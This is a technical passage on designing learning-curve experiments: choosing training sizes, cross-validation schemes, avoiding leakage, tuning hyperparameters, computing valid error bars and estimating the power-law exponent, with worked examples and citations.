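The exponent is a slope on logarithmic axes, so it helps to space the training sizes evenly on a log scale, with each size a fixed multiple of the one before. If the pool holds M = 2,000 labelled examples, doubling from 50 gives the sizes 50, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. Across that range, an excess risk with b = 1 shrinks by a factor of 32, and one with b = 1/2 by a factor of 5.7. Some papers, including the survey by Mohr and van Rijn, call these sizes anchors.

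Doubling also takes little compute. One pass through the six sizes uses 3,150 training examples, about half of them at the largest size. Equal steps of 50 up to 1,600 would use 26,400, and half of the sizes would be above 800. Inria's *Effect of the sample size in cross-validation*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, uses five evenly spaced sizes from 10% to 100% of the training data, and four of them lie within a factor of 3.1 of one another. These sizes are enough to show whether the error has levelled off, which is the tutorial's aim, but they give little information about the slope at small N.

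A finer grid of training sizes can reveal narrow bumps. Yan and colleagues, for example, made each size about 9% larger than the last. But at that spacing, an excess risk with b = 1 falls by only 8% from one size to the next, so a local slope computed from two neighbouring sizes is mostly noise.

The smallest and largest training sizes have the most influence on the exponent. In a straight-line fit to the logarithms of the excess risk at the six sizes above, a 10% error in the excess at N = 50 or N = 1,600 shifts the exponent by 0.020, compared with 0.004 for the same error at N = 200 or N = 400.

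This is a problem because a power law is least likely to hold at the smallest sizes. Mukherjee, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating Dataset Size Requirements for Classifying DNA Microarray Data*, used a permutation test to decide where the curve should start. For each training set, they trained more than 50 additional classifiers on the same examples with shuffled labels. They kept a size only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled classifiers did better than the average real one. On five easier problems, such as telling tumours from normal tissue, 10 to 20 training examples were typically enough to pass the test. Three harder problems, which involved predicting the outcome of a treatment, needed 40 to 60 of the 50 to 70 available examples, which left too few sizes for a proper fit.

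Percentages can also produce training sizes that are too small. Ding trained on 1% to 100% of the training data, and in the smallest dataset, with 303 heart patients, 1% is two or three patients.

### Repeated K-fold cross-validation

Viering and Loog describe the usual way to estimate the curve from one pool:

1. Shuffle the pool and split it into K equal folds.
2. Set one fold aside for testing. The other K − 1 folds are the training part.
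3. For each size N, draw N examples from the training part, train the method on them from scratch, and measure its error on the whole test fold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each of the other folds as the test fold, and average the K errors at each size.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with R different shuffles, and average again.

With K = 5 and R = 10, the six sizes need 6 × 5 × 10 = 300 fits, 50 at each size. The largest usable N is M(K − 1)/K, which is 1,600 here. Choosing K = 10 would raise it to 1,800, only a sixth of a doubling on a log scale, and would need twice as many fits.

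Each model has seen exactly N random examples and nothing from its test fold, so the average is an unbiased estimate of R(N).

The drawback is waste at small N. At N = 50, each fit ignores 1,550 examples that it could have used for testing.

### Other ways to split the data

Monte Carlo cross-validation avoids that waste. For each fit, the experimenter draws N random training examples and tests on all the rest. N can be almost as large as the pool, but the test set is then very small. Mukherjee and colleagues used this method with ten training sizes and 50 random splits per size. Their rule allowed as few as ten test examples, in which case the error rate measured on each split can only be a multiple of 0.1.

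The scheme also uses the examples unevenly. With 50 splits at N = 1,600, each example appears in the test set ten times on average, but some appear four times and others sixteen, so an unusual patient can get extra weight by chance. In the K-fold plan, every example appears in a test fold exactly ten times at every size.

A third option is to use one fixed test set for every fit. The table compares the schemes for a pool of 2,000, with 50 fits per size and a fixed test set of 400. The last column applies when the experimenter can generate data.

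| | Repeated 5-fold | Monte Carlo | Fixed test set | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases per fit at N = 50 | 400 | 1,950 | 400 | Any number |
| Test cases per fit at N = 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 400 | Any number |
| Largest N | 1,600 | 1,999 | 1,600 | No limit |
| Times each example is a test case at N = 1,600 | 10 | 10 on average | 50 for 400 examples, 0 for the rest | 1 |

Monte Carlo's advantage at N = 50 is smaller than it looks in the first row, because five folds together test on all 2,000 examples in the pool, and Monte Carlo can't test on more distinct examples than that.

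A fixed test set suits large pools, where setting aside a few hundred thousand cases still leaves plenty for training. It is easy to keep untouched, and every model is tested on the same cases. But if those cases happen to be harder than average, the whole error curve shifts up, and retraining does not average the shift away. On Ding's heart data, the fixed test set had only about 61 patients.

The experimenter still has to vary the training set. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026), a study of who goes on to have a child, tested its models on one holdout set and drew 30 random training subsets at most sizes, but only one at two and three million people. At each size, Rubachev and colleagues trained every method on the same subset, using ten seeds. Their averages therefore cover the randomness of the algorithm but not the choice of training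 examples, so their points belong to an individual learning curve. The difference from a curve averaged over training sets is probably small with 10,000 or more examples, but it would matter a lot at N = 50.

The test set also determines which risk the curve measures. Rubachev and colleagues took most of their main test sets from a later period than the training data, because companies apply such models to data collected after training. They also held out rows from the training period as a control. The theoretical rates assume that training and test data come from the same distribution, so only the control can be used to test those rates.

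With a simulator, the experimenter can draw fresh training and test sets for every fit. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) sets out the procedure for medical risk models. The researcher specifies how common the outcome is, how many predictors there are and how strongly they predict the outcome, and then generates data to match. A model trained on one very large sample and tested on another gives the best attainable performance. In a rate experiment, this measures the error floor directly, which is never possible with a real dataset.

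The software package in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) automates a similar procedure, but it tracks the 20th percentile of performance at each size instead of the mean, because its users want a sample size that will be adequate in four studies out of five. The 1/N predictions are about the mean, so an experiment that measures the rate should average the runs at each size. Any simulator's curve describes only the simulated population, which may be simpler than the real one.

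### Nested or independent subsets

Within a fold, the experimenter can shuffle the training part once and take the first 50 examples, then the first 100, and so on. These subsets are nested, because each contains all the smaller ones. Alternatively, the experimenter can draw a new subset at every size.

Rubachev and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Ding all used nested subsets, in which each larger training set contains the smaller ones. Ding did so to reduce sampling noise between sizes. If the first 100 examples are unusually informative, the set of 200 includes them too, so the difference between the two errors is less noisy than with separate draws. Nesting also matches how data accumulate in practice.

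With nested training sets, errors at neighbouring sizes are correlated. A curve from one nested sequence can look smooth and still be far from the expected curve, and a fit that treats its points as independent will understate the uncertainty. Reshuffling the data for each of the R repeats deals with the first problem but not the second.

Hoiem and colleagues instead divided the data into separate parts, for example training four classifiers on four separate quarters. Training sets of the same size then don't overlap, which makes the scatter in their results easier to interpret. But a pool of 1,600 examples gives 32 such sets at N = 50 and only one at N = 1,600. Any scheme that reuses a pool will have overlap between its largest training sets. In the 5-fold plan, two training sets of 1,600 from the same shuffle share 1,200 examples, while two random sets of 50 share about one.

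### Class proportions and grouped records

Stratifying a split keeps the proportion of each class the same as in the pool. Viering and Loog note that experimenters often stratify the training sets to reduce the variance of the estimated curve. Stratifying the test folds has few drawbacks.

Stratifying the training subsets is riskier, because R(N) averages over all random training sets, including lopsided ones. Take the earlier example of a learner that can only answer "always positive" or "always negative", with 55% of labels positive. With a random training set of 100, it picks the wrong answer about 16% of the time, which gives an expected excess error of 0.016. A stratified training set always has 55% positives, so the learner always picks the right answer and the measured excess error is zero at every size. Few real learners are this sensitive, but stratifying still understates the excess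 error whenever part of the difficulty at small N comes from having to estimate how common each class is.

Yan and colleagues stratified the test splits but left the training subsets random, so some small training sets contain only one class. If one class makes up 10% of the pool, a random set of 16 has none of it 19% of the time, and many classifiers can't be trained on such a set. Dropping those runs would leave an average over only the training sets with more than one class. For a rate experiment, it is better to score each such run as a model that always predicts the one class in its training set.

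If a pool contains several records from the same person, a model can do well on test records by recognising people from its training data. To prevent this, the experimenter should assign whole people to folds, as in the subject-grouped plan in *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for detecting this kind of error. Sensor data have a similar problem. Kruzel and Klein (2026), in *Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, cut motion recordings into one-second windows, each sharing half of its readings with the next. With a random split, many test windows would share half their readings with a training window.

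### Preprocessing inside the training set

Most methods need the data prepared first, for example by filling in missing values, rescaling each feature, or selecting the most useful features. Each step uses estimates from the data. If those estimates include the test cases, information about them leaks into the model and the measured error is too low.

The leak is worst when the step uses the labels. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recreates a well-known demonstration with data that have very many features. Accuracy was 93.3% when the features were chosen on the whole dataset before cross-validation, but 51.7% when they were chosen again inside each training fold. With enough features, some will match the test labels by chance.

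Preparation steps that use only the inputs do less harm. Yan and colleagues built every curve twice, computing these steps once from the whole dataset and once from the training set alone. When the only step was filling in missing values, 1% to 2% of the curves differed significantly at one or more sizes. With feature scaling, 8% to 15% did. They consider the leak acceptable for choosing between models when all the data is already available, but not for deciding how much data to collect.

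For a learning curve, every preparation step has to use only the N examples drawn for that fit, a stricter rule than in ordinary cross-validation. Suppose the experimenter computes the input scaling from all 1,600 examples in the training part and then draws 50 of them for training. Nothing has leaked from the test fold, but the model has benefited from the inputs of 1,600 examples while its error is plotted at N = 50. This lowers the left end of the curve and makes the exponent too small.

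### Fixed or retuned settings

Hyperparameters are settings that the experimenter chooses before training, such as the strength of a penalty or the learning rate of a neural network. The experimenter can hold them fixed at every N or choose them again at each N. The two designs can give different exponents even for the same method on the same data.

The box method for smooth functions predicts the average output in each box of width h, and the rate at which its error falls depends on whether h is retuned at each training size. With one feature and all constants set to 1, its excess error is about h² + 1/(Nh). If h stays at 0.1, there are ten boxes, and the excess error falls towards a floor of 0.01 as 10/N, the least-squares rate for a model with ten parameters. If the experimenter chooses the best h at each size, the excess error is about 1.89/N^(2/3) and falls towards zero.

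| N | Excess error, h fixed at 0.1 | Excess error, best h at each N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.0041 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.0009 |

The fixed design has b = 1 and the retuned design has b = 2/3, but the retuned design does at least as well at every training size. An experimenter should hold the settings fixed to test the 1/N prediction for a model of fixed size, and retune to find out how much the error would fall in practice with more data.

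Ding held the settings at standard values for every N to isolate the effect of data and keep the results of many participants comparable. But a fixed value can be unsuitable for part of the range, as was the penalty that reduced Ding's Lasso coefficients to zero. Viering and Loog warn that a curve will be suboptimal if the settings are tuned only once, because the best values can depend strongly on N.

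"Fixed" can also be ambiguous. Scikit-learn, which Ding used, adds the Lasso penalty to the average error per example, so a fixed penalty has the same relative strength at every N. In ridge regression, a similar linear method, it adds the penalty to the total error, so the penalty's influence fades as N grows. For neural networks, the experimenter has to decide whether to fix the number of training steps or the number of passes through the data. In one experiment, Rubachev and colleagues trained every network for 100,000 steps of 1,024 examples, which is about 10,000 passes through the smallest training set and 10 through the largest. To avoid hurting results on the small sets, they saved the network every 1,000 steps and used the version with the lowest error on separate validation data.

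To retune at each N without leaking test data, the experimenter runs a second cross-validation inside the N training examples. This is called nested cross-validation and is unrelated to nested subsets. The experimenter chooses the settings with the lowest error on the inner folds, retrains on all N examples with those settings, and measures the error on the outer test fold. The inner-fold error of the chosen settings is too optimistic to use as the result, because it is low partly by luck.

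This is expensive. With 20 candidate settings and five inner folds, each of the 300 fits becomes 101, or 30,300 in total. Researchers have found several cheaper compromises:

- In the births study, the researchers tuned the survey model once per size and used the result for all 30 subsets of that size. With 20 candidates and five folds, the plan above would then need only 900 fits.
- Hoiem and colleagues chose the initial learning rate once per curve, using one subset, and adapted only the training schedule to each N.
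- Rubachev and colleagues tried 100 settings for most methods at each size and compared them on a fixed validation set.

Tuning once per training size is safe with a separate holdout set, as in the births study. In repeated cross-validation, however, the examples used for tuning would later appear in test folds. Tuning once per size also makes each point on the curve depend on a single noisy choice. In an example with no real signal, the software in *bioLeak* selected penalties of 0.93, 0.84 and 0.003 in three outer folds. If one of these values had been used for every run at that size, the estimated error would have depended on which one it was.

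A fixed validation set gives the method labelled data that is not counted in N. On a search-ranking task, Rubachev and colleagues had about 600,000 validation examples, 60 times as many as their smallest training set of 10,000. Someone with only 10,000 labelled examples could not tune that well. Kruzel and Klein also used a fixed validation set, to decide when to stop training. In both designs, the error at small N is lower than it would be with only N labels, so the curve is probably too flat. To avoid this, N should include every labelled example that influences the model, including those used for tuning.

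The validation data should also come from the same distribution as the test data. On several tasks, Rubachev and colleagues found that neural networks tuned on data from the training period got worse on later data as the training set grew, even though their error on the training period kept falling. Networks tuned on later data generally stayed level or improved.

### How much tuning is enough

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, measured how the amount of tuning affects a fitted curve. They trained small language models, networks that predict the next piece of a text, with 4 million to 268 million parameters. At each model size they tried random combinations of seven settings, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and kept the best loss. They trained larger models on proportionally more text, up to 32 pieces per parameter, and used checkpoints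 during each run to measure the loss for eight amounts of data. Their fitted formula is the sum of a floor, a power law in the number of parameters and a power law in the amount of data.

They fitted this formula to models of up to 34 million parameters and tested its predictions on larger ones. With 4 combinations per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy for a reliable fit. A law appeared with 64, but it predicted the larger models poorly, and its predictions were accurate only with 256. Other choices mattered less. For example, they counted parameters in six ways, and each gave a reasonable law.

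Small models needed the most tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random hyperparameter combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, against 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore all miss that range 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% of the time for the larger one. Using the same small number of tries at every size thus inflates the error most at the small sizes, which makes the curve too steep. This evidence comes from models that grew along with the data. With model size fixed, adding data made tuning only slightly easier when the model was small, so an ordinary learning curve may suffer less from this problem.

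They also estimated how many random tries a search needs. Near the best settings, the loss rises like a bowl, but usually in only one or two directions. They call the number of these directions the effective number of hyperparameters. With two, the share of combinations whose loss is within a given distance of the best is proportional to that distance. The best of m tries is then, on average, 1/(m + 1) of the way from the best possible loss to the loss at the edge of the bowl. This gap shrinks as 1/m² with one effective hyperparameter and as 1/m^(2/3) with three. A search that needs 100 tries with two effective hyperparameters would need about 14 with one and about 860 with three to reach the same gap. The calculation ignores random variation between runs with identical settings.

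In their experiments, the effective number fell from about two to one as models grew. They concluded that small sizes should get many runs that each use little compute, and the largest size a few runs that use most of the total compute. They have not yet tested this allocation. Their main searches followed the same pattern, with 867 combinations at 4 million parameters and 64 at 268 million.

### What to record

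For each fit, the experimenter should save the size N, the repeat and fold numbers, the indices of the training and test examples, the random seeds, the chosen hyperparameters and the test error. The average at each N is not enough to tell whether a single fold caused a bump in the curve, or to compute valid error bars. The experimenter should also save the preprocessing code with the results, because Ding found that different people following the same protocol with the same seed still obtained different exponents.

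In a rate experiment, the seeds for the splits and for the algorithm should change from run to run, and the file should list both. Lourie and colleagues fixed all their seeds, so the order of the training text stayed the same and runs differed mainly in their settings. This makes the settings easier to compare, but the results cannot show how much the loss would vary with a different sample of text.

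Failed runs should stay in the results file, because leaving them out changes the slope if failures are more common at small N. Yan and colleagues stored the error message and marked the score as missing, which let them trace most of the missing scores to training sets with a single class and methods that cannot handle negative inputs. Lourie and colleagues reported how many runs failed in each search.

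Saving the prediction for every test case also helps, because the choice of error measure affects the exponent. Ding and Rubachev and colleagues reported regression errors as the square root of the mean squared error. If the squared error falls as 1/N towards zero, its square root falls only as 1/√N, so a correct 1/N prediction would seem to fail. The experimenter can use the saved predictions to compute whichever loss is used in the theory, without retraining.

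## Error bars for a cross-validated curve

Repeated cross-validation gives an average test error at each training size, and each average depends partly on chance. The pool is a sample, so another 2,000 patients from the same population would give a different curve. The patients are split at random into training and test sets. Each test set is finite, so the error measured on it is only an estimate of the model's risk. Some learners, such as neural networks, start from random weights, so training twice on the same examples gives two different models.

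A valid standard error has to account for all of these sources of variation. The usual choice, the spread among the runs, misses most of the variation that comes from the pool.

### What repeats cannot remove

Take a very simple learner that ignores the inputs and always predicts the average output in its training set. If the outputs have variance σ² and the loss is squared error, its learning curve is exactly

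R(N) = σ²(1 + 1/N)

The floor is σ² and the exponent is 1. Now suppose the experimenter has one pool of M examples and repeats the cross-validation without limit. The average over every possible choice of N training examples and a test case is

s²(1 + 1/N)

where s² is the sample variance of the M outputs. The noise from splitting is gone, but the curve is still off by the factor s²/σ². For Gaussian outputs and M = 2,000, that factor has a standard deviation of 3.2%. More repeats cannot reduce it, because no repeat adds a new example to the pool.

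Repeated 10-fold cross-validation on this pool also gives nearly identical estimates, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005σ² from one shuffle to the next. The true standard error is 0.032σ², 64 times larger.

The estimates agree because they use the same data. Each shuffle uses every example in the pool for testing once. Within a shuffle, any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine folds, or 8/9 of their examples.

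The overlap between random subsets also grows with N. The learner's prediction has variance σ²/N over fresh training sets, but only σ²(1/N − 1/M) over subsets of a single pool of M examples. With M = 2,000, the variance over subsets is 97.5% of the true variance at N = 50 and 20% at N = 1,600. Error bars based on the spread among runs therefore shrink too fast as N grows.

### Sampling variance and split noise

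O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, proved an exact formula that separates these sources. An example affects the estimate in two ways. Its own loss counts when it is a test case, and as a training example it changes the models that the experimenter tests on other cases. Let v_i be example i's share of all the test evaluations, and w_i its share of all the training places. The main part of the variance is

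σ_test² · Σv_i² + σ_train² · Σw_i² + 2γ · Σv_i·w_i

Here σ_test² measures how much some examples are harder to predict than others. σ_train² measures how much examples differ in their effect on the risk of a model trained on them, scaled by the training size. γ is the covariance of these two properties of an example, and it is positive if hard examples also tend to be bad training data. Further terms cover the joint effects of two or more examples.

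The shares v_i and the shares w_i each add up to 1, so the main part is smallest when all of them equal 1/M. K-fold cross-validation achieves this, because in each shuffle every example is a test case once and a training example K − 1 times. Its variance is therefore about (σ_test² + σ_train² + 2γ)/M, whatever the number of folds. O'Connell and Speiser show that leave-one-out cross-validation (K = M) usually has the smallest variance, and that textbooks are generally wrong when they warn, as they often do, that many folds increase the variance because the training sets overlap more.

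Monte Carlo cross-validation lacks this balance. With S random splits that each train on a fraction p of the pool and test on the remaining fraction q, the uneven use of examples adds

(1/(M·S)) · [ (p/q)·σ_test² + (q/p)·σ_train² − 2γ ]

If the training terms are negligible, ten random splits with 10% test sets have 1.9 times the variance of one 10-fold run, which needs the same number of fits. About 35% of the examples never appear in a random test set, while others appear three or more times. The difference in variance shrinks with more splits, and with 50 splits and 20% test sets, the variance is only 8% higher than for ten shuffles of 5-fold cross-validation.

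An earlier calculation for a linear network learning from noise-free data gave a consistent result (Barber, 1996, *Finite Size Effects in Neural Network Algorithms*). For the same amount of training computation, the variance of repeated K-fold was typically less than 5% above that of the best possible scheme, and the variance of Monte Carlo splitting was typically less than 25% above it.

For R independent shuffles of K-fold cross-validation, the total variance is exactly

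sampling variance + (split noise of one shuffle) / R

The sampling variance comes from the draw of the pool, and every scheme with the same pool and training size shares it. The split noise comes from the random assignment to folds, and repeats can reduce only this part. O'Connell and Speiser checked their formula on simulated data with a kernel smoother, a method that predicts a weighted average of nearby outputs. In 51 combinations of error measure, sample size and scheme, the measured variance was between 0.992 and 1.060 times the variance given by the formula.

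The theorem assumes that each model is tested on every example outside its training set. In the 5-fold plan from the previous section, this is true only at the largest size, N = 1,600. At N = 50, each fit uses a random 50 of the 1,600 training examples, and this random choice adds split noise that the formula does not cover.

### A corrected standard error

The simplest repair widens the usual standard error by a factor that depends on the design. Suppose J fits give J test errors, each with variance τ², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

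τ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

The sample variance of the J errors estimates τ²(1 − ρ), because it reflects only the differences among them. The usual formula for the variance of their mean divides the sample variance by J, which leaves out the effect of the correlation ρ. The sample variance should instead be multiplied by 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ).

The correlation is unknown, so Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, set it to the share of the pool that each test set covers. The multiplier becomes 1/J + (test size)/(training size). With J = 100 fits and a test-to-train ratio of 1/9, it is 0.01 + 0.111 = 0.121. The usual multiplier is 0.01, so the corrected standard error is about 3.5 times the usual one.

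| Fits | Usual variance factor | Corrected variance factor | Ratio of standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.211 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.121 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.112 | 10.6 |

Adding fits can make the usual standard error arbitrarily small, but the corrected standard error never falls below a third of the spread among the fits.

Ten shuffles of 10-fold cross-validation on 2,000 examples give 100 fold errors for the learner that predicts the average. The usual formula gives 0.0095σ² for the standard error of their mean, the corrected one gives 0.033σ², and the true value is 0.032σ². The correction works well here even though Nadeau and Bengio derived it for Monte Carlo splits.

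The corrected error bar relies on a guess about ρ, however. O'Connell and Speiser show that the guess is right for a large pool when the learner minimises the same smooth loss that the experimenter reports, as in the example. Otherwise the error bar can be too wide or too narrow.

The formula needs another adjustment for a learning curve. At N = 50 in the 5-fold plan, each test set has 400 cases, so the ratio of test to training size is 8 and the error bar comes out far too wide. The ratio is meant to represent the overlap between test sets, each of which covers a fifth of the pool. Two random sets of that size share a fifth of their cases, so ρ is at most about 0.2 and the second term should be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

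### Why no formula is always right

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution if it uses only the errors from a single run. In such a run, every example has one held-out loss. The covariances among these losses take only three values: a₁ is the variance of a single loss, a₂ the covariance of two losses in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance of two losses in different folds. The variance of the average is

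a₁/M + a₂·(M/K − 1)/M + a₃·(M − M/K)/M

The ordinary standard error, the standard deviation of the M losses divided by √M, includes only the first term. With M = 1,000 and K = 10, a correlation of 0.001 between losses in different folds adds 0.9 times the first term, which nearly doubles the variance. A single run cannot reveal such a correlation, because an unlucky pool raises all the losses together and leaves the differences among them unchanged.

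An experimenter therefore needs either an extra assumption or extra computation. One useful assumption is that the learner minimises the reported loss, as when logistic regression is scored by log loss. Near the minimum of the risk, a small change in the parameters hardly changes the risk, so the training terms σ_train² and γ fade as the training set grows, and the ordinary standard error becomes correct. The training terms can remain if the reported loss differs from the one minimised. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulation, these terms made up 45% of the main part of the variance for the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability.

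Even when the losses match, the pool may be too small for the ordinary intervals to be reliable. Bates and colleagues fitted a linear regression with 20 features and found that the ordinary 90% intervals missed the true error too often until the pool reached about 400 examples. They also simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, only four of which mattered, and fitted a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty. There the intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, because the true variance was 2.65 times the estimate.

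Their remedy spends more computation. It is called nested cross-validation, like the tuning procedure in the previous section, but it has a different purpose:

1. Set aside one of the K folds, and run (K − 1)-fold cross-validation on the rest to get an error estimate.
2. Train a model on all the rest, and measure its error on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two numbers. Subtract the test noise in the second number, estimated as the variance of the losses in that fold divided by its size.
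4. Average the results over all K folds and many shuffles.

The cross-validation in step 1 does not use the fold set aside, so the squared difference is, on average, the squared error of the estimate plus the test noise. Subtracting the noise leaves the squared error. This is the error for a slightly smaller pool, so Bates and colleagues multiply it by (K − 1)/K.

The table shows how often 90% intervals missed the average error over training sets, which is what a learning curve plots. The target miss rate is 10%.

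| Simulated problem | Ordinary intervals | Nested intervals | Width, nested to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 100 examples, 20 features | 17% | 7% | 1.23 |
| Lasso logistic regression, 90 examples, 1,000 features | 30% | 14% | 1.53 |
| Lasso logistic regression, 200 examples, 1,000 features | 22% | 10% | 1.66 |
| Lasso regression, 100 examples, 500 features | 30% | 8% | 1.89 |

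The scheme targets the error of the one model fitted to the pool rather than the average error, because Bates and colleagues found no similar estimate for the average. In linear regression, this makes the intervals somewhat wider than necessary for a learning curve. The scheme also takes a lot of computation. With ten folds and the 200 shuffles that Bates and colleagues used, it requires 20,000 fits for a single training size.

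### How the intervals perform in practice

Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, compared 13 methods on 19 tabular problems, most of them simulated. For each setting, they drew 500 datasets of 100 to 10,000 examples and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the true error, estimated on 100,000 extra cases.

They dropped any method whose intervals contained the true error less than 85% of the time on average, or whose intervals were more than about twice as wide as necessary. With 100 or 500 examples, two computationally intensive methods, the nested scheme and Nadeau and Bengio's conservative Z, had accurate coverage and intervals only slightly wider than necessary. Conservative Z splits the pool into two halves, computes the estimate separately in each, and uses the squared difference between them to measure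 variance. It is conservative because half the pool gives a noisier estimate than the whole.

A single split that used 90% of the data for training also had reliable coverage, because it reuses no data, but its intervals were much wider than those from the corrected formula. Repeating 2-fold cross-validation five times, another popular method, did worse. With random forests, its coverage was about 90% on the smallest datasets and fell sharply as the datasets grew. With the other learners, its coverage settled near 95% only once the datasets had about 5,000 examples.

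Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues attribute the 2-fold method's failure with random forests to its training on half the data. A forest's error keeps falling as N grows, so its error at M/2 is a poor estimate of its error at M. A learning curve does not have this problem, because the experimenter plots each error at the training-set size that produced it. The benchmark therefore slightly underrates methods with small training sets when the purpose is a learning curve.

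Every method did very badly under the standard losses on three problems with extreme outliers or strongly correlated features. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues left these problems out of the main comparison. Capping the largest errors improved coverage considerably, but a capped loss defines a different risk, and its learning curve may have a different exponent.

### Too few mistakes to count

When the error rate is very low, the test set can be the largest source of noise. Suppose a classifier with a true error of 0.1% is tested on 2,048 cases. The expected number of mistakes is about two, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the relative standard error is 70%. Over 20 independent runs, each with fresh test cases, the expected total is about 41 mistakes and the relative standard error falls to 16%.

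| True error | Expected mistakes in 2,048 cases | Relative standard error, one run | Relative standard error, 20 runs | Chance of no mistakes in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 205 | 7% | 1.5% | about 0 |
| 1% | 20 | 22% | 5% | about 0 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 70% | 16% | 13% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 221% | 49% | 81% |

For small error rates, the relative standard error is roughly one over the square root of the number of mistakes. Getting it down to 10% takes about 100 mistakes, which means 100,000 test cases at an error rate of 0.1%. Averaging the 20 runs helps less if they share one fixed test set. Repeated K-fold has the same limitation, since ten shuffles of a pool of 2,000 examples produce 20,000 test results but still only test 2,000 different examples.

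These figures assume that every trained model has the same risk. In general, the variance of a measured error rate over independent runs is

Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/T

where p is the risk of the trained model, which changes with the training set, and T is the number of test cases. The first term can be large. Take the threshold learner from the theory section that places its threshold at the lowest positive example. With N = 1,000, its average error is about 0.1%, and the standard deviation of its risk over training sets is also about 0.1%. On 2,048 test cases, the relative standard error is therefore 122% for one run and 27% for the average of 20. Unlimited test cases would only reduce the second figure to 22%, so beyond this point new training sets are worth more than new test cases.

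### Errors that move the whole curve

The errors in the points on a cross-validated curve are correlated because the points all come from one pool, and in the usual plan the same test fold is used for every training-set size. For the learner that predicts the average, unlimited repeats give s²(1 + 1/N) at every N, where s² is the pool's sample variance. A pool with an unusually large variance therefore raises every point by the same percentage.

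Error bars on the separate points are then a poor measure of the uncertainty in the slope. With M = 2,000, the curve has exactly the right shape, with a floor of s² and an exponent of 1, even though each point has a standard error of about 0.032σ², which is 50 times the excess risk of σ²/1,600 at N = 1,600. It is also possible to overstate the evidence, because six points that all lie above a theoretical curve may be one piece of evidence rather than six.

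More repeats therefore improve the slope estimate more than the error bars suggest. In the same example, with ten shuffles of five folds, split noise makes up less than 1% of the standard error at N = 1,600, but it is about 40% of the excess risk there and about 21% at N = 50. Each shuffle draws new splits, so this noise shifts points on the curve by different amounts and directly affects the fitted exponent.

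Most learners fall somewhere between these extremes, because the pool affects the shape of the curve as well as its height. To measure both effects, the experimenter can resample whole curves. One way extends the conservative Z method:

1. Split the pool of 2,000 at random into two halves of 1,000.
2. Run the complete experiment in each half, at every size up to 800, to get two curves.
3. At each size, subtract one curve from the other. For each pair of sizes, multiply the two differences and divide by two. This estimates the covariance of the errors at those sizes, or the variance if the two sizes are the same.
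4. Repeat with a dozen or more random halvings, and average.

The two halves share no examples, so their curves are independent and we can estimate the sampling variance without assuming a correlation. The estimates apply to a pool of 1,000, and the variance for the full pool should be roughly half as large. This method can't give an error bar at the largest training size, 1,600, because each half has only 1,000 examples.

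The bootstrap draws M examples with replacement from the pool of M, runs the complete experiment on the new pool, and repeats this many times. Copies of the same example must stay on the same side of every split, or models will train on their own test cases. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) reduces the computation for a single training size by running only a few splits on each bootstrap pool. It uses a random-effects model to separate the variance between pools from the variance between splits of the same pool. With k splits per pool, the variance of the pool averages is the sampling variance plus 1/k of the variance between splits, so the split contribution can be subtracted. The same calculation works for the covariance between two training sizes.

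O'Connell and Speiser note that a precise answer takes thousands of fits. Duplicates also raise the right-hand end of a bootstrap curve. At N = 1,600, a training set from a bootstrap pool of 2,000 contains only about 1,000 different examples, so the error is higher than with 1,600 distinct ones. At N = 50, there is usually at most one duplicate. The resampled curves are therefore flatter than the original on average, and the experimenter should use their spread but not their average slope.

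If a simulator generates a new pool for every curve, neither method is necessary, because the standard deviation among the curves divided by the square root of their number is a valid standard error for the average curve.

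## Fitting the curve and estimating the exponent

Several methods can estimate the exponent from the average error at each training size. The simpler ones assume that the error floor is known. Fitting the floor along with the exponent removes that assumption but makes the exponent estimate much less precise.

### Local slopes

The quickest way to estimate the exponent is to take the local slope between neighbouring training-set sizes. If the floor is known, as it can be in a simulation, the experimenter subtracts it from the error first. Otherwise the slope is calculated from the raw error and comes out too small.

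Local slopes are very noisy. If each measured excess risk has an independent relative standard error r, the slope between N₁ and N₂ has a standard error of about r√2/ln(N₂/N₁). For r = 0.1, this is 0.20 across a doubling and 1.6 between neighbouring points on the 9% grid that Yan and colleagues used. Successive slopes also tend to alternate, because a measured error that is too high makes the slope before it too small and the slope after it too large. On a curve with b = 1, noise can easily produce a slope of 0.7 followed by one of 1.3.

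A power law has the same slope everywhere, so a steady drift in the local slopes over several doublings means that the floor is wrong or that the curve does not follow a power law in this range. Averaging the local slopes is a poor way to estimate the exponent, however, because the middle errors cancel and the average depends only on the two end points. With six sizes, each double the last, and 10% noise, the standard error of that average is 0.041.

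### A straight line on logarithmic axes

A least-squares line through log(R(N) − c) against log N uses every point, and the exponent is minus its slope. The standard error is

SE(b) = r / √( Σ(ln Nᵢ − average of ln N)² )

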